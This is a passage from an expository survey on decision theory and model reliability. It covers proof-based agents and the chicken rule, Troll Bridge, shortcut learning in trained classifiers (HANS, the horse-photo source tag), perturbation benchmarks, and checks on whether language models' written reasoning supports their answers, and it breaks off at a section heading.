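Slepnev proved two lemmas about this agent for Newcomb's problem, and they carry over to the five-and-ten universe. Lemma 1 states that PA proves the true conditional for each action, "A() = 5 → U() = 5" and "A() = 10 → U() = 10". Both follow from the text of U, whatever the code of A is.

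Lemma 2 states that if PA is sound, it proves no other utility for either action, so it does not prove, for example, "A() = 10 → U() = 0".

1. By Lemma 1, PA also proves A() = 10 → U() = 10.
2. U returns only one utility, so PA proves A() ≠ 10.
3. The agent finds this out in its first step and takes the $10.
4. PA has therefore proved something false, which contradicts its soundness.

If PA also proved A() ≠ 5, the agent would take whichever bill it checked first, and one of the two proved statements would still be false.

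The agent therefore stores 5 and 10 and takes the $10. The order in which it tries utilities no longer matters, because the oracle answers yes only to the true ones. With the rule added, the agent stores only correct values and takes the $10 under all nine search orders in the earlier table.

PA cannot prove Lemma 2, since that would mean proving its own consistency. The same limit makes the design possible. PA can verify the completed run of an ordinary program, but not this agent's run, because that depends on the oracle answering no, which PA can never prove.

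### A version with a length limit

PA can eventually prove which action an agent without an oracle takes, so Nesov's version for such agents only has to stop the agent from predicting its action before it decides.

Suppose the natural proofs about the two bills are each at most L symbols long, and the agent checks proofs in order of length. It will have found both by the time it has checked every proof up to length L. Before it starts this search, the agent searches all proofs up to a longer limit M for one that rules out an action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action that the proof rules out.

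A limit slightly above 2L is enough for the first search. Any spurious proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 0" that the agent could find in time to act on would be at most L symbols long. Combined with the natural proof that the $10 yields 10, it would prove A() ≠ 10 in only slightly more than 2L symbols. The agent would have found that proof in its first search and taken the $10, making A() ≠ 10 false, so a sound system contains no such proof.

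The designer has to know L, or at least an upper bound on it. That is hard in a universe like Slepnev's, where a long calculation in one branch makes the natural proof long too. If the designer sets the limit too low, the guarantee no longer holds. The protection also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so doubling the length squares the number the agent has to check.

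### Whether another search order would do

By Corollary 4.6 in Benson-Tilsen's paper, mentioned earlier, a fixed search order can protect an oracle-using agent without a special rule only if it starts, for every action, with a value at least as high as any possible payoff (infinity, if payoffs have no upper limit). If that value is higher than every payoff, PA cannot prove that the agent rejects any action, so the order has the same effect as the chicken rule.

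Other orders fail because the agent can reject the action with the lowest first-tried value even when that action pays the most. Suppose the agent tries 50 first for the $5 bill and 100 first for the $10 bill, and the $10 bill pays 60. Since 60 and 100 are both greater than 50, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that the agent takes the $10 bill however much the $5 bill pays. If the $5 bill pays 1,000, the agent gets 940 less than it could have.

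The argument works only if the neglected action could pay more than the one the agent takes. When there are only a few possible payoffs, this may not be the case. For example, if the only possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, the order that tries 10 first for the $5 bill and 5 first for the $10 bill also finds the better bill every time. The corollary is therefore slightly too strong as stated, but it holds whenever payoffs have no upper limit.

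Later versions of the agent, written in provability logic (the logic of the □ symbol), drop the explicit rule for playing chicken. A commenter under *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that they don't need it. One of them, the agent that keeps every provable conditional and takes the best, plays chicken without a separate step. PA can also prove slightly more about these agents than about Slepnev's 2011 agent, since it can sometimes prove which action they take, as in Fallenstein's harmless counterexample.

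### What the rule costs

Benson-Tilsen calls the rule "not a wholly satisfactory solution" because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. Most programs that reason about themselves would benefit from knowing what they will do. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

The guarantee requires soundness, not just consistency. Slepnev's post first said that a violation of Lemma 2 would make the proof system inconsistent, and a reader corrected this to "unsound". An agent can end up with less money if it checks the $10 bill first and uses the earlier example of a consistent but unsound theory, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent".

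1. The theory proves that it is itself inconsistent, and so that it proves every sentence, including A() ≠ 10.
2. By the agent's code, it would then take the $10 in its first step. So the theory proves A() = 10, and therefore A() ≠ 5.
3. The theory is in fact consistent, so it does not prove A() ≠ 10, and the agent's check of the $10 bill finds nothing.
4. The agent then checks the $5 bill, learns that the theory proves A() ≠ 5, and takes the $5.

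So the rule makes this agent take the wrong bill. People can sometimes prove a system sound from outside it, but the agent can't do this for the system it reasons in. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, for example, includes a proof, checked in Lean, that everything its proof system proves is true.

The order of the checks can also prevent cooperation between two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they differ only in that order. Suppose the first agent starts by checking whether PA proves that it won't defect, and the second starts by checking whether PA proves that it won't cooperate. PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both statements, so the first agent would defect and the second would cooperate and get 0. PA therefore cannot prove that cooperating yields 2 for the second agent, and the two never cooperate,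 although identical copies would.

*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* raises a different objection. Its example is an agent that always pictures the number on a bill just before taking it. Someone might prove from scans of the agent's brain that it will picture a 5, without first proving that it will take the $5. They can also prove that if it takes the $10, it will picture a 10. Assuming that it takes the $10 then leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. The chicken rule doesn't prevent this because it doesn't cover what the agent pictures.

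This objection fails against the agents described above. The two facts about pictures imply that the agent does not take the $10, so PA proves that too, and an oracle would report it. The 2L limit in Nesov's version is meant to catch such combinations. An agent would be vulnerable to the objection only if its check covered fewer proofs than that. But the post is right that the rule prevents one kind of contradiction without defining a legitimate counterfactual.

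For an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs, the natural counterpart is to immediately take any action that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this rule may only raise the action's probability from zero to an infinitesimal.

### Troll Bridge

In Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, an agent must decide whether to cross a bridge with a troll under it. Crossing safely is worth 10, and staying on this side is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", the troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10. The problem descends from Eisenstat's counterexample on proof length. The troll, which is part of the environment, judges the agent's reason as an auditor would.

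In the purely logical version, the dumb reason is an inconsistent proof system, which would let the agent prove that crossing is good regardless of the facts.

```
U():  if A() = cross:
          if PA is inconsistent, return −10
          otherwise, return 10
      otherwise, return 0

A():  if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10", cross
      otherwise, don't cross
```

The agent is a shortened version of an agent that takes the action with the highest provable payoff. It also plays chicken implicitly, because if PA proved that it doesn't cross, PA would also prove that crossing yields 10, and the agent would cross. PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe, but the agent proves that crossing yields −10, by the following argument inside PA.

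1. Suppose PA proves "A() = cross → U() = −10".
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By the agent's code, PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10".
4. U can't return both −10 and 10, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. PA can check that the search in line 3 succeeded, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
6. By lines 4 and 5, PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
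7. Lines 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, it gets −10. So if this conditional is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it.

A commenter noticed that the post applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. Ending that supposition before applying the theorem, as in line 7, avoids the problem.

The agent does not cross and gets 0. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, when it seems that it should be unsure. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski does not object to the choice itself. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, and this agent acts only on proofs.

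The chicken rule helps to explain the mistake. The rule guarantees that PA cannot rule out any action, so there is always some situation, consistent with PA's axioms, in which the agent takes the action it actually rejects. In such a situation, PA "proves" that the agent rejects the action, and the rule then makes the agent take it. The agent is in effect judging crossing by what would happen if its own logic had broken down. This does no harm in the five-and-ten universe, where the $10 bill pays 10 even to an agent whose logic has broken down, but the troll makes the payoff for crossing depend on whether the agent's logic has broken down.

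Demski compares this with the smoking lesion, a standard problem in decision theory in which a lesion makes people want to smoke and gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An agent following evidential decision theory treats its action as evidence about the world, so it chooses not to smoke because smoking is evidence of the lesion. A proof-based agent likewise adds "I cross" to its axioms and examines what follows, including any conclusions about its own defects.

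The outcome of the logical version depends on small details of the agent. Suppose the agent collects every provable payoff for both actions, takes the action with the highest one, and doesn't cross if they tie. If PA were inconsistent, both actions would provably yield 10, so they would tie and the agent wouldn't cross. Crossing therefore implies that PA is consistent. PA can prove this, so the agent crosses and gets 10. In the discussion, a commenter raised a similar doubt about the agent's default action. Demski replied that one can adapt the troll to each agent, for example by having it also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default, and added that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action.

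### Refusing to cross when the loss is tiny

An agent that weighs risks should find the bridge easier. In the probabilistic version, the agent assigns probability 1 to whatever is provable and 0 to whatever is refutable. It follows these rules in order:

1. If crossing has probability 0, cross.
2. If not crossing has probability 0, don't cross.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff, and don't cross in a tie.

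The first two rules are the probabilistic chicken rule. They ensure that the agent never has to calculate an expected payoff conditional on an event with probability 0. If the agent crosses because of the first rule, the troll blows up the bridge.

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10.
2. Then the agent is certain of it, and expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
3. Suppose it crosses anyway. The expected payoffs were against crossing, so it must have used the first rule.
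4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then it does. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The agent refuses to cross, however small the loss from an explosion. If the loss were only 0.000001, an agent that gave the bridge a one-in-a-million chance of being safe would expect to gain by crossing. This agent would still refuse, because it is certain of the explosion. It can't weigh its possible inconsistency as one risk among others, because a proof overrides any earlier estimate.

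This result is stronger than the logical version, because the agent now makes a choice that looks wrong by its own standards. A reader objected that the result assumes the agent knows every provable fact, while a real agent might cross before it found the proof. Demski answered that the agent needs only to respect the proofs it finds and to find this one eventually, and pointed to the version of Löb's theorem for bounded agents. Demski conceded that this takes extra assumptions, since nothing guarantees that a limited search will find the right proof.

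### Random exploration

One possible safeguard is to make the agent occasionally cross the bridge at random, so that it can see that the bridge holds. Learning systems commonly use this kind of exploration, and in ordinary cases it corrects false beliefs about rejected actions.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how an agent can fail when it gets its beliefs from logical induction, a betting market for mathematical statements. In the five-and-ten problem, a trader who holds most of the market's wealth can bet that the agent will do badly if it takes the $10 bill. The agent then takes the $5, which voids the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat it the next day. If the agent takes each bill at random with a small probability ε, some of these bets count, and the trader loses money on them. The agent then learns to take the $10 except in a share of rounds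 no larger than about ε.

Exploration has its own problems. The agent will eventually try a disastrous action, such as pressing a button that destroys the world, an example from Demski's later post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. Taking an action at random can also have different results from choosing it. *Two Major Obstacles* describes a universe that pays a little for taking the $10, but far more if the agent's own market predicted that it would take the $5. The market can't predict a random choice, so exploring never changes the prediction, and the $10 looks slightly better in every random trial. The agent learns to take the $10 nearly always and misses the larger reward.

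The troll counts random exploration as a dumb reason to cross, so it blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. The Löbian argument then still works almost unchanged. Suppose it is provable that crossing in this round yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses. Its reason can't have been that crossing looked good, so it was exploring or following the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge in either case.

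*Troll Bridge* also states, without proving it, that an exploring agent that uses logical induction may cross deliberately for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and apparently learn that the bridge is safe. Eventually it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing, because the proof outweighs its long record of good results.

An agent that learns from rewards without doing any logic is less vulnerable. If it initially expects crossing to be good, it crosses on purpose, gets a reward of 10, and keeps crossing, but if it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only when exploring and gets blown up each time. Demski doesn't count this as a true Troll Bridge, because the result depends on the agent's initial beliefs. A stricter troll could also punish any crossing that a history of safe crossings doesn't justify, but then no agent could build up such a history, and refusing to cross would be sensible.

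### Whether the refusal is a mistake

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane if put differently. In this version, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The bridge would therefore blow up, so the agent had better stay where it is.

Demski replied with a chess example. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves, but thinks: "Only poor players put their queen in danger. A poor player would bungle the checkmate. So if I make this move, I will bungle it." The player judges the move foolish and predicts its outcome from that judgment, but should work out where the move leads before judging it.

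The commenter answered that a player whose skill varies from day to day has good reason to take a foolish-looking move as a bad sign. Demski accepted this and limited the criticism to cases where the *only* thing that makes the move look foolish is the prediction that one will play badly after making it. Demski also allowed that the purely logical agent might be reasoning sensibly, since it has an independent reason not to cross: it cannot prove the bridge safe. The probabilistic agent has no such independent reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk, so its belief that crossing is foolish is supported only by itself.

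Another reader pointed out that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the agent should not use this inference to decide whether to cross, because it should consider only what crossing would cause. An auditor who checked the agent's proof line by line would therefore find no errors, and might even agree with its conclusion.

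Some defenders of proof-based decision theory reject the problem as unfair. They think it makes perfect sense for the agent to treat PA's consistency as something its action controls, so the troll is punishing good reasoning. Demski regards this as the main point of disagreement over the logical version, and accepts that a fair test must use a notion of "dumb" that the theory's supporters would recognise.

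A practical suggestion was to have the agent stop reasoning before it reaches the spurious proof. But that proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its other conclusions are still unreliable. It would also need a way to identify which reasoning to avoid without first carrying it out.

The designer cannot simply remove the chicken rule either. Demski points out that the spurious proofs it prevents are much more common than trolls, so removing it would make things worse unless something else prevented those proofs. One possible conclusion is that Troll Bridge is too hard, and that agents will always be vulnerable to this kind of reasoning.

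*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* is more hopeful. It proposes that an agent keep its estimate of an action's consequences separate from what it can prove given the action. Suppose the agent has learned from experience to expect 10 from crossing. Even if it were provable that crossing yields −10, the agent would still expect 10 and cross for that reason, and the bridge would hold. The claim that crossing yields −10 would then be provable but false, so Löb's theorem can't be used to derive a proof of it. The proof never appears, so the two estimates agree in practice.

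Demski argues that the estimates need to match, because otherwise a bookmaker could offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. It is difficult to find rules that make the estimates match in real situations without forcing them to match in hypothetical ones. Demski had not constructed an agent that does this, so the design is still only a plan. Of the two approaches, only the chicken rule is supported by a proof so far.

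### When the payoff depends on the reason

The guarantees for the chicken rule all concern problems in which PA can prove what each action yields, which it cannot do in Troll Bridge. The logical version is still fair in the formal sense. Because PA is consistent, every program that crosses gets 10, including one whose entire code is "cross", but PA cannot prove that payoff. The probabilistic version is unfair in the full sense, because two programs that both cross can get different payoffs depending on which rule made them cross.

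In the logical version, an auditor can delete the agent's definition and see that the code of U alone does not imply a payoff of −10. In the probabilistic version, U refers to the rule the agent used, so deleting the agent leaves the payoff of crossing undefined. The auditor can no longer compare the agent's stored value with the value of crossing, because that value depends on the agent's reasons for crossing.

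The troll is an auditor whose verdict changes the payoff. The agent never crosses for a bad reason, so the audit's only effect is to stop it from crossing for a good one. Without the troll, PA could prove that crossing yields 10, and the same agent would cross.

An auditor can avoid this by examining the log after the payoff is settled and not letting the verdict affect the payoff. The universe program then contains no audit for the agent to reason about. But if the verdict decides whether the agent plays again, and the agent cares about later rounds, the audit is part of the universe program.

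## Tests for shortcuts in trained models

Proof-based agents are mainly theoretical. Most AI systems in use are trained models, and no programmer writes their decision rules. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the right answers on a set of examples, and the developers then test it on examples they held back. The two sets usually come from the same source, so they share the same coincidental patterns. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but isn't what makes that answer right. If it also predicts the right answer in the training data, a model can learn it, score well on the test and be right for the wrong reason.

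Researchers often call a model's reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans phenomenon, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that Hans had learned to rely on his questioners' subtle facial expressions. He could not answer when he could not see a face. Hiding the face was a perturbation test, since a horse that understood the question would not have needed to see the questioner's face.

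### Sentence pairs that break a shortcut

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. With that assumption, it would wrongly conclude that the first sentence also entails "The actor was paid by the judge".

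McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS around three rules of this kind.

| The first sentence entails… | A pair for which the rule is wrong |
|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| any complete grammatical part of it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

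The models' training data was MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. Of these, 2,158 support the first rule and only 261 contradict it. Those 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the first sentence but not in the second. A model could get those 133 right with another shortcut, by answering "contradiction" whenever it finds that pattern.

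HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, and the rules give the right answer for only half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time. All four had scored well on MNLI's own test, where BERT got about 84%. On HANS they nearly always answered that the first sentence entails the second, so they were almost perfect on the pairs where the rules work but mostly scored below 10% on the rest, where guessing would have scored 50%. When the second sentence swapped the first's subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT got none right.

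A low score could also mean that HANS is hard. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of it, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. But the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "entails" (75%) or "does not entail" (77%), so they were probably not using the three rules. The models made nearly all their mistakes in the direction the rules predict, which is better evidence of a shortcut than the low score itself.

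McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS, which made the training set about 8% larger. The retrained models did very well on HANS, except that one model, which has no access to word order, still failed on pairs that require it. The improvement didn't always extend to kinds of sentence missing from the new pairs. In one experiment, none of the added passive sentences entailed the second sentence in the pair. BERT then got 0% on passive sentences that did, perhaps because the retraining had replaced one shortcut with another, that a passive sentence never entails anything.

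### The horse pictures with a tag

Building HANS required guessing in advance which shortcuts a model might use. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found one that nobody had noticed. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a classifier's output to score each pixel's contribution. The scores add up to the output, and a heatmap displays them over the picture.

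Two image classifiers tested on a well-known set of 9,963 photographs were both good at recognising horses. Heatmaps showed which parts of a photograph influenced each classifier's decision. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the heatmap for an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there giving the picture's source.

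Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by editing photographs. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's output for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Reading heatmaps one at a time takes a lot of work, so they also wrote a program that groups similar ones. It found four ways in which the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses. One used the horse and rider, one used hurdles and other riding equipment, and two used the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The program also found that the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two classifiers, recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding at the edges of the picture. The padding is there only because the network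 needs square images. People had missed this when they looked through the network's heatmaps by hand.

### Training against a known shortcut

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tried to prevent shortcuts during training. Someone first marks the features that should be irrelevant to each example. Training then minimises the usual error plus a penalty:

λ Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

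Here xₙ_d is feature d of example n, such as the brightness of one pixel. Aₙ_d is 1 if someone has marked that feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to answer k. The derivative measures how much the model's output would change if the feature changed slightly. The penalty grows when a marked feature influences the output, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to getting the answer right.

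In one test, Ross and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without the penalty, the network got 99.6% right in training and only 55% in the test. The same kind of network had scored 96% on a test with the ordinary pictures, so it could recognise digits but had learned to use the squares instead. They report that the penalty overcomes the problem.

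In another of their datasets, two rules work equally well. Every picture in the first class has four corners of the same colour and three top-middle pixels of different colours, and no picture in the second class has either property. The network learned the corner rule every time they trained it. When they penalised it for relying on the corners, it learned the other rule and was just as accurate.

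One way to search for shortcuts that nobody has marked is to train a model, mark the features that influence it most, train another model that has to avoid them, and repeat until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. The result is a set of models that are accurate for different reasons. An expert then has to choose among them, because the data can't show which rule is the intended one.

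### Tests on current models

McCoy and colleagues could count the training examples that supported each rule. This is rarely practical for today's language models, whose training data is vast and often unpublished. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, argues that a model's score includes both answers it worked out and answers it recalled from similar training examples, and that asking harder questions does not separate the two. Many researchers therefore take problems a model can already solve and change them slightly.

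*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys results of this kind, including some on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. GPT-3 largely failed the standard tests. Later models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of them but can still fail after simple changes to the problem. Those later models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

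Some changes to a problem should change the answer. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday encounters between people and robots, was run on models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both from 2026. Some of its episodes give the model explicit norms for the situation. A model might pass such an episode without using the norms, because they agree with what it learned in training. To test for this, *LUDIUS* reversed the norms. In 56 of the 57 cases in which a model had passed under the original norms, it also passed under the reversed ones. Habit alone could not produce both passes, so the models' behaviour in those 56 cases depended on the stated norms. The figure excludes cases in which a model failed under the original norms.

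Other changes to a problem should not affect the answer. Akimitsu wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one correct answer, and made a second version of each by adding a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed. Akimitsu also varied whether the prompt asked for an explanation, which gave four versions of every problem. Thirty-eight language models answered each version five times.

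Accuracy was 58.7% on the clean problems, and the extra passage lowered it by 12.3 percentage points. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the passage, and the worst affected lost 27.3 points. The other model gained 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. Models that reason step by step by default lost about as much as models that can't. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the drop caused by the passage. The models also tended to rate the problems with the passage as easier than the clean ones.

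*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer simple questions every time. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions come in 136 groups of four. Each group has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). A model gets credit for a group only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts, for 16 right answers in total.

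The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but got full credit for only 85.8% of the groups on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of the questions and 92.4% of the groups. Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7% of the groups, and the weakest model got 18.6%.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores therefore apply to questions that are unusually tricky for models.

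### What a drop in accuracy can mean

A model that depends on a shortcut should do worse when the shortcut stops working, but its performance can also drop for other reasons.

Noise can lower the score, because a language model's answers usually vary from one attempt to the next and the rule requires 16 right answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all 16 right with probability 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The top five models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster in certain groups of questions. Each of the five still solved every group at least once in four attempts, so they could do all the tasks. People would also lose points under this rule. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

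Kelly and colleagues also define a score that requires a model to answer one question correctly on every attempt. Comparing it with the score for a whole group would help distinguish random slips from trouble with particular variants. Random slips are not a plausible explanation for the results of Akimitsu's experiment, because they would affect both versions of a problem equally, and answers were about as stable across the five attempts with the passage as without it.

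Misperception is another possible cause. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers on their test to visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include a picture, so perception errors are more common than the mix of questions would suggest. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounts for 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%.

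*TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive puzzles like those websites use to tell people from bots, and sorts the failures of leading models by cause. Misreading the screen caused 57.1% of them. Misjudging depth alone caused 152 failures, while applying the wrong criterion, perhaps the closest category to a shortcut, caused 39. Even on tasks meant to test reasoning, such as mentally rotating or folding an object, misreading the screen caused 35 of 63 failures. An auditor who saw only the scores on these tasks could easily mistake errors in perception for errors in reasoning.

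The changed problem may also be inherently harder. Akimitsu's passages add about 37 words to problems that are typically 226 words long. The experiment has no version with a neutral passage of the same length, so part of the loss could come from the extra reading. McCoy and colleagues addressed this difficulty by testing people on HANS and checking the direction of the models' mistakes.

Akimitsu's result also differs from the source-tag case because the clean economics problems do not contain the extra passage, so no model can have relied on it to solve them. The drop shows that the models' reasoning is easy to mislead, but it doesn't show that their correct answers to the clean problems rested on a bad reason. Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained direct evidence about the original decision, because the classifier stopped giving the right answer when they removed a tag that was present when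 it answered correctly.

To show that a model uses a shortcut, an auditor should therefore name the shortcut, predict the specific wrong answers it would cause, and confirm that the model gives those answers in a case where a model with a good reason would be right. HANS and the tagged Ferrari meet this standard. A drop from 97% to 86% on simple questions is not enough to show a shortcut, although it matters a great deal to anyone who needs the model to be right every time.

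### Moral judgements

The same two kinds of change can test whether a model's moral judgements depend on morally relevant features. Suppose a model says it was wrong for someone to read a friend's diary. The verdict should change if the friend had given permission, but not if the diary were a different colour. A model that condemns the reader even with permission may have judged the first case correctly only because stories about reading diaries usually involve a betrayal.

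Song and colleagues describe several studies, most from 2023 and 2024, in which models failed the second kind of test. The models gave contradictory moral judgements, or judged less well, when someone reworded a question slightly or asked it in another language. If a model consistently gives opposite verdicts on two wordings of the same case, at least one verdict depends on something other than the facts of the case. But without repeated runs of each wording, the difference could be noise.

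Moral tests are also difficult because people disagree about which features are relevant. Whether a harm was intended matters a lot in some moral theories and little in others. Even a change of language may not be neutral if it suggests a country with different customs. *LUDIUS* avoids this disagreement by stating the norms, so everyone can agree on what the model should do when the norms change. But this tests whether a model can follow norms, which it could do perfectly while being a poor judge of which norms are good.

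### How shortcuts differ from spurious proofs

A model that relies on a shortcut resembles an agent that acts on a spurious proof, because both ignore something that should matter. The agent that tries 0 first for both bills still takes the $10 when the $5 bill pays 20. BERT still answers "entails" when the doctor and the lawyer change places. In both cases the original test can't reveal the fault, because a good reason would have led to the same answer.

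Spurious proofs and shortcuts have different causes, however. The conclusion of a spurious proof is true only because of what the agent does. A shortcut is a statistical regularity that doesn't depend on the model's decisions, and it doesn't involve Löb's theorem. The horse photographs had their tags before anyone trained a classifier on them, and the classifier's output had no effect on the tags.

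Acting on a shortcut can make its prediction false, unlike acting on the spurious proof, which makes its conclusion true. In one of Ross and colleagues' examples, researchers had trained a model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to need readmission. It learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern was real, because those patients had received better care. If a hospital had relied on the model and given them less care, more of them would have been readmitted, and the pattern would have weakened or disappeared.

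Shortcuts also have exceptions in the training data. About four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, and 261 pairs in MNLI contradicted the first of the three rules. More varied examples can therefore weaken a shortcut, as they did when McCoy and colleagues retrained their models, but the agent that wrongly takes the $5 never encounters an exception.

Perturbation tests are easier to interpret for a trained classifier than for a proof-based agent, because changing a payoff can itself create or remove a spurious proof. Editing a photograph doesn't change the classifier's parameters, so any change in its output must come from the edit. The result still applies only to that photograph, since the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in different ways in different photographs.

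The remedies also differ. If the proof system is sound, the chicken rule blocks every form of spurious proof, whereas Ross and colleagues' penalty only discourages a model from using features that someone has thought to mark.

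## Checking the written reasoning and inner workings of language models

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. An auditor can read this reasoning much as they would read a proof-based agent's log, and ask whether the steps are valid and whether the answer depended on them. A proof-based agent's action depends on the proofs in its log by construction, because the program chooses the action by comparing the payoffs in the proofs it has found. A language model has no such rule. It calculates each piece of text from everything before it, so the reasoning can influence the answer, but nothing forces the answer to follow from the reasoning.

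Whether a model's written reasoning is valid is a separate question from whether its answer depended on that reasoning. A model that remembers an answer from its training data could write a flawless derivation that had no effect on its answer. Another model could rely on its written steps and reach the correct answer only because two mistakes cancel out.

### Correct answers with flawed steps

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example of mistakes that cancel. Asked for 15% of 80, a model multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15. The product is 16, but the model writes 12, which is the correct answer to the question.

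To find out how common such answers are, Advani collected 10,734 pieces of written reasoning from three small models released in 2023 and 2024. The models answered questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and ARC (school science). Three other language models scored every step 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Advani calls the reasoning flawed if its average score over all steps, the "Reasoning Integrity Score", is below 0.8.

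By this measure, 50% to 69% of each model's correct answers came with flawed reasoning.

| Questions | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| School science (ARC) | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| Combining facts (HotpotQA) | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average of the three | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

Advani suggests that Qwen has the highest rate because it writes more steps and so has more chances to make a mistake.

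Under this threshold, a single wrong step can make a short answer count as flawed but not a long one. One wrong step in four gives 0.75, which counts as flawed, while one in five gives exactly 0.8, which does not. A ten-step argument with one fatal error scores 0.9 and passes. Advani acknowledges that an average can miss a failure of the argument as a whole. The judges agreed fairly well on a sample of 500 steps (a kappa of 0.657, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but this doesn't show that their judgments were correct.

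An average also counts mistakes that the model later abandoned. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) records which earlier statements each step builds on. In the reasoning models it covers, 79.6% of the mistakes never connected to the final answer, often because the model had gone back and tried something else. Another 6.0% were used to reach a final answer that was still correct, as in the example of 15% of 80. To check whether an answer has a valid argument, an auditor should therefore trace the steps that lead to the answer and grade only those.

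When Advani told small models to criticise their own reasoning, their scores usually fell because they introduced new mistakes. Supplying passages that contained the relevant facts raised the scores on mathematics and on HotpotQA.

### Stronger models and harder problems

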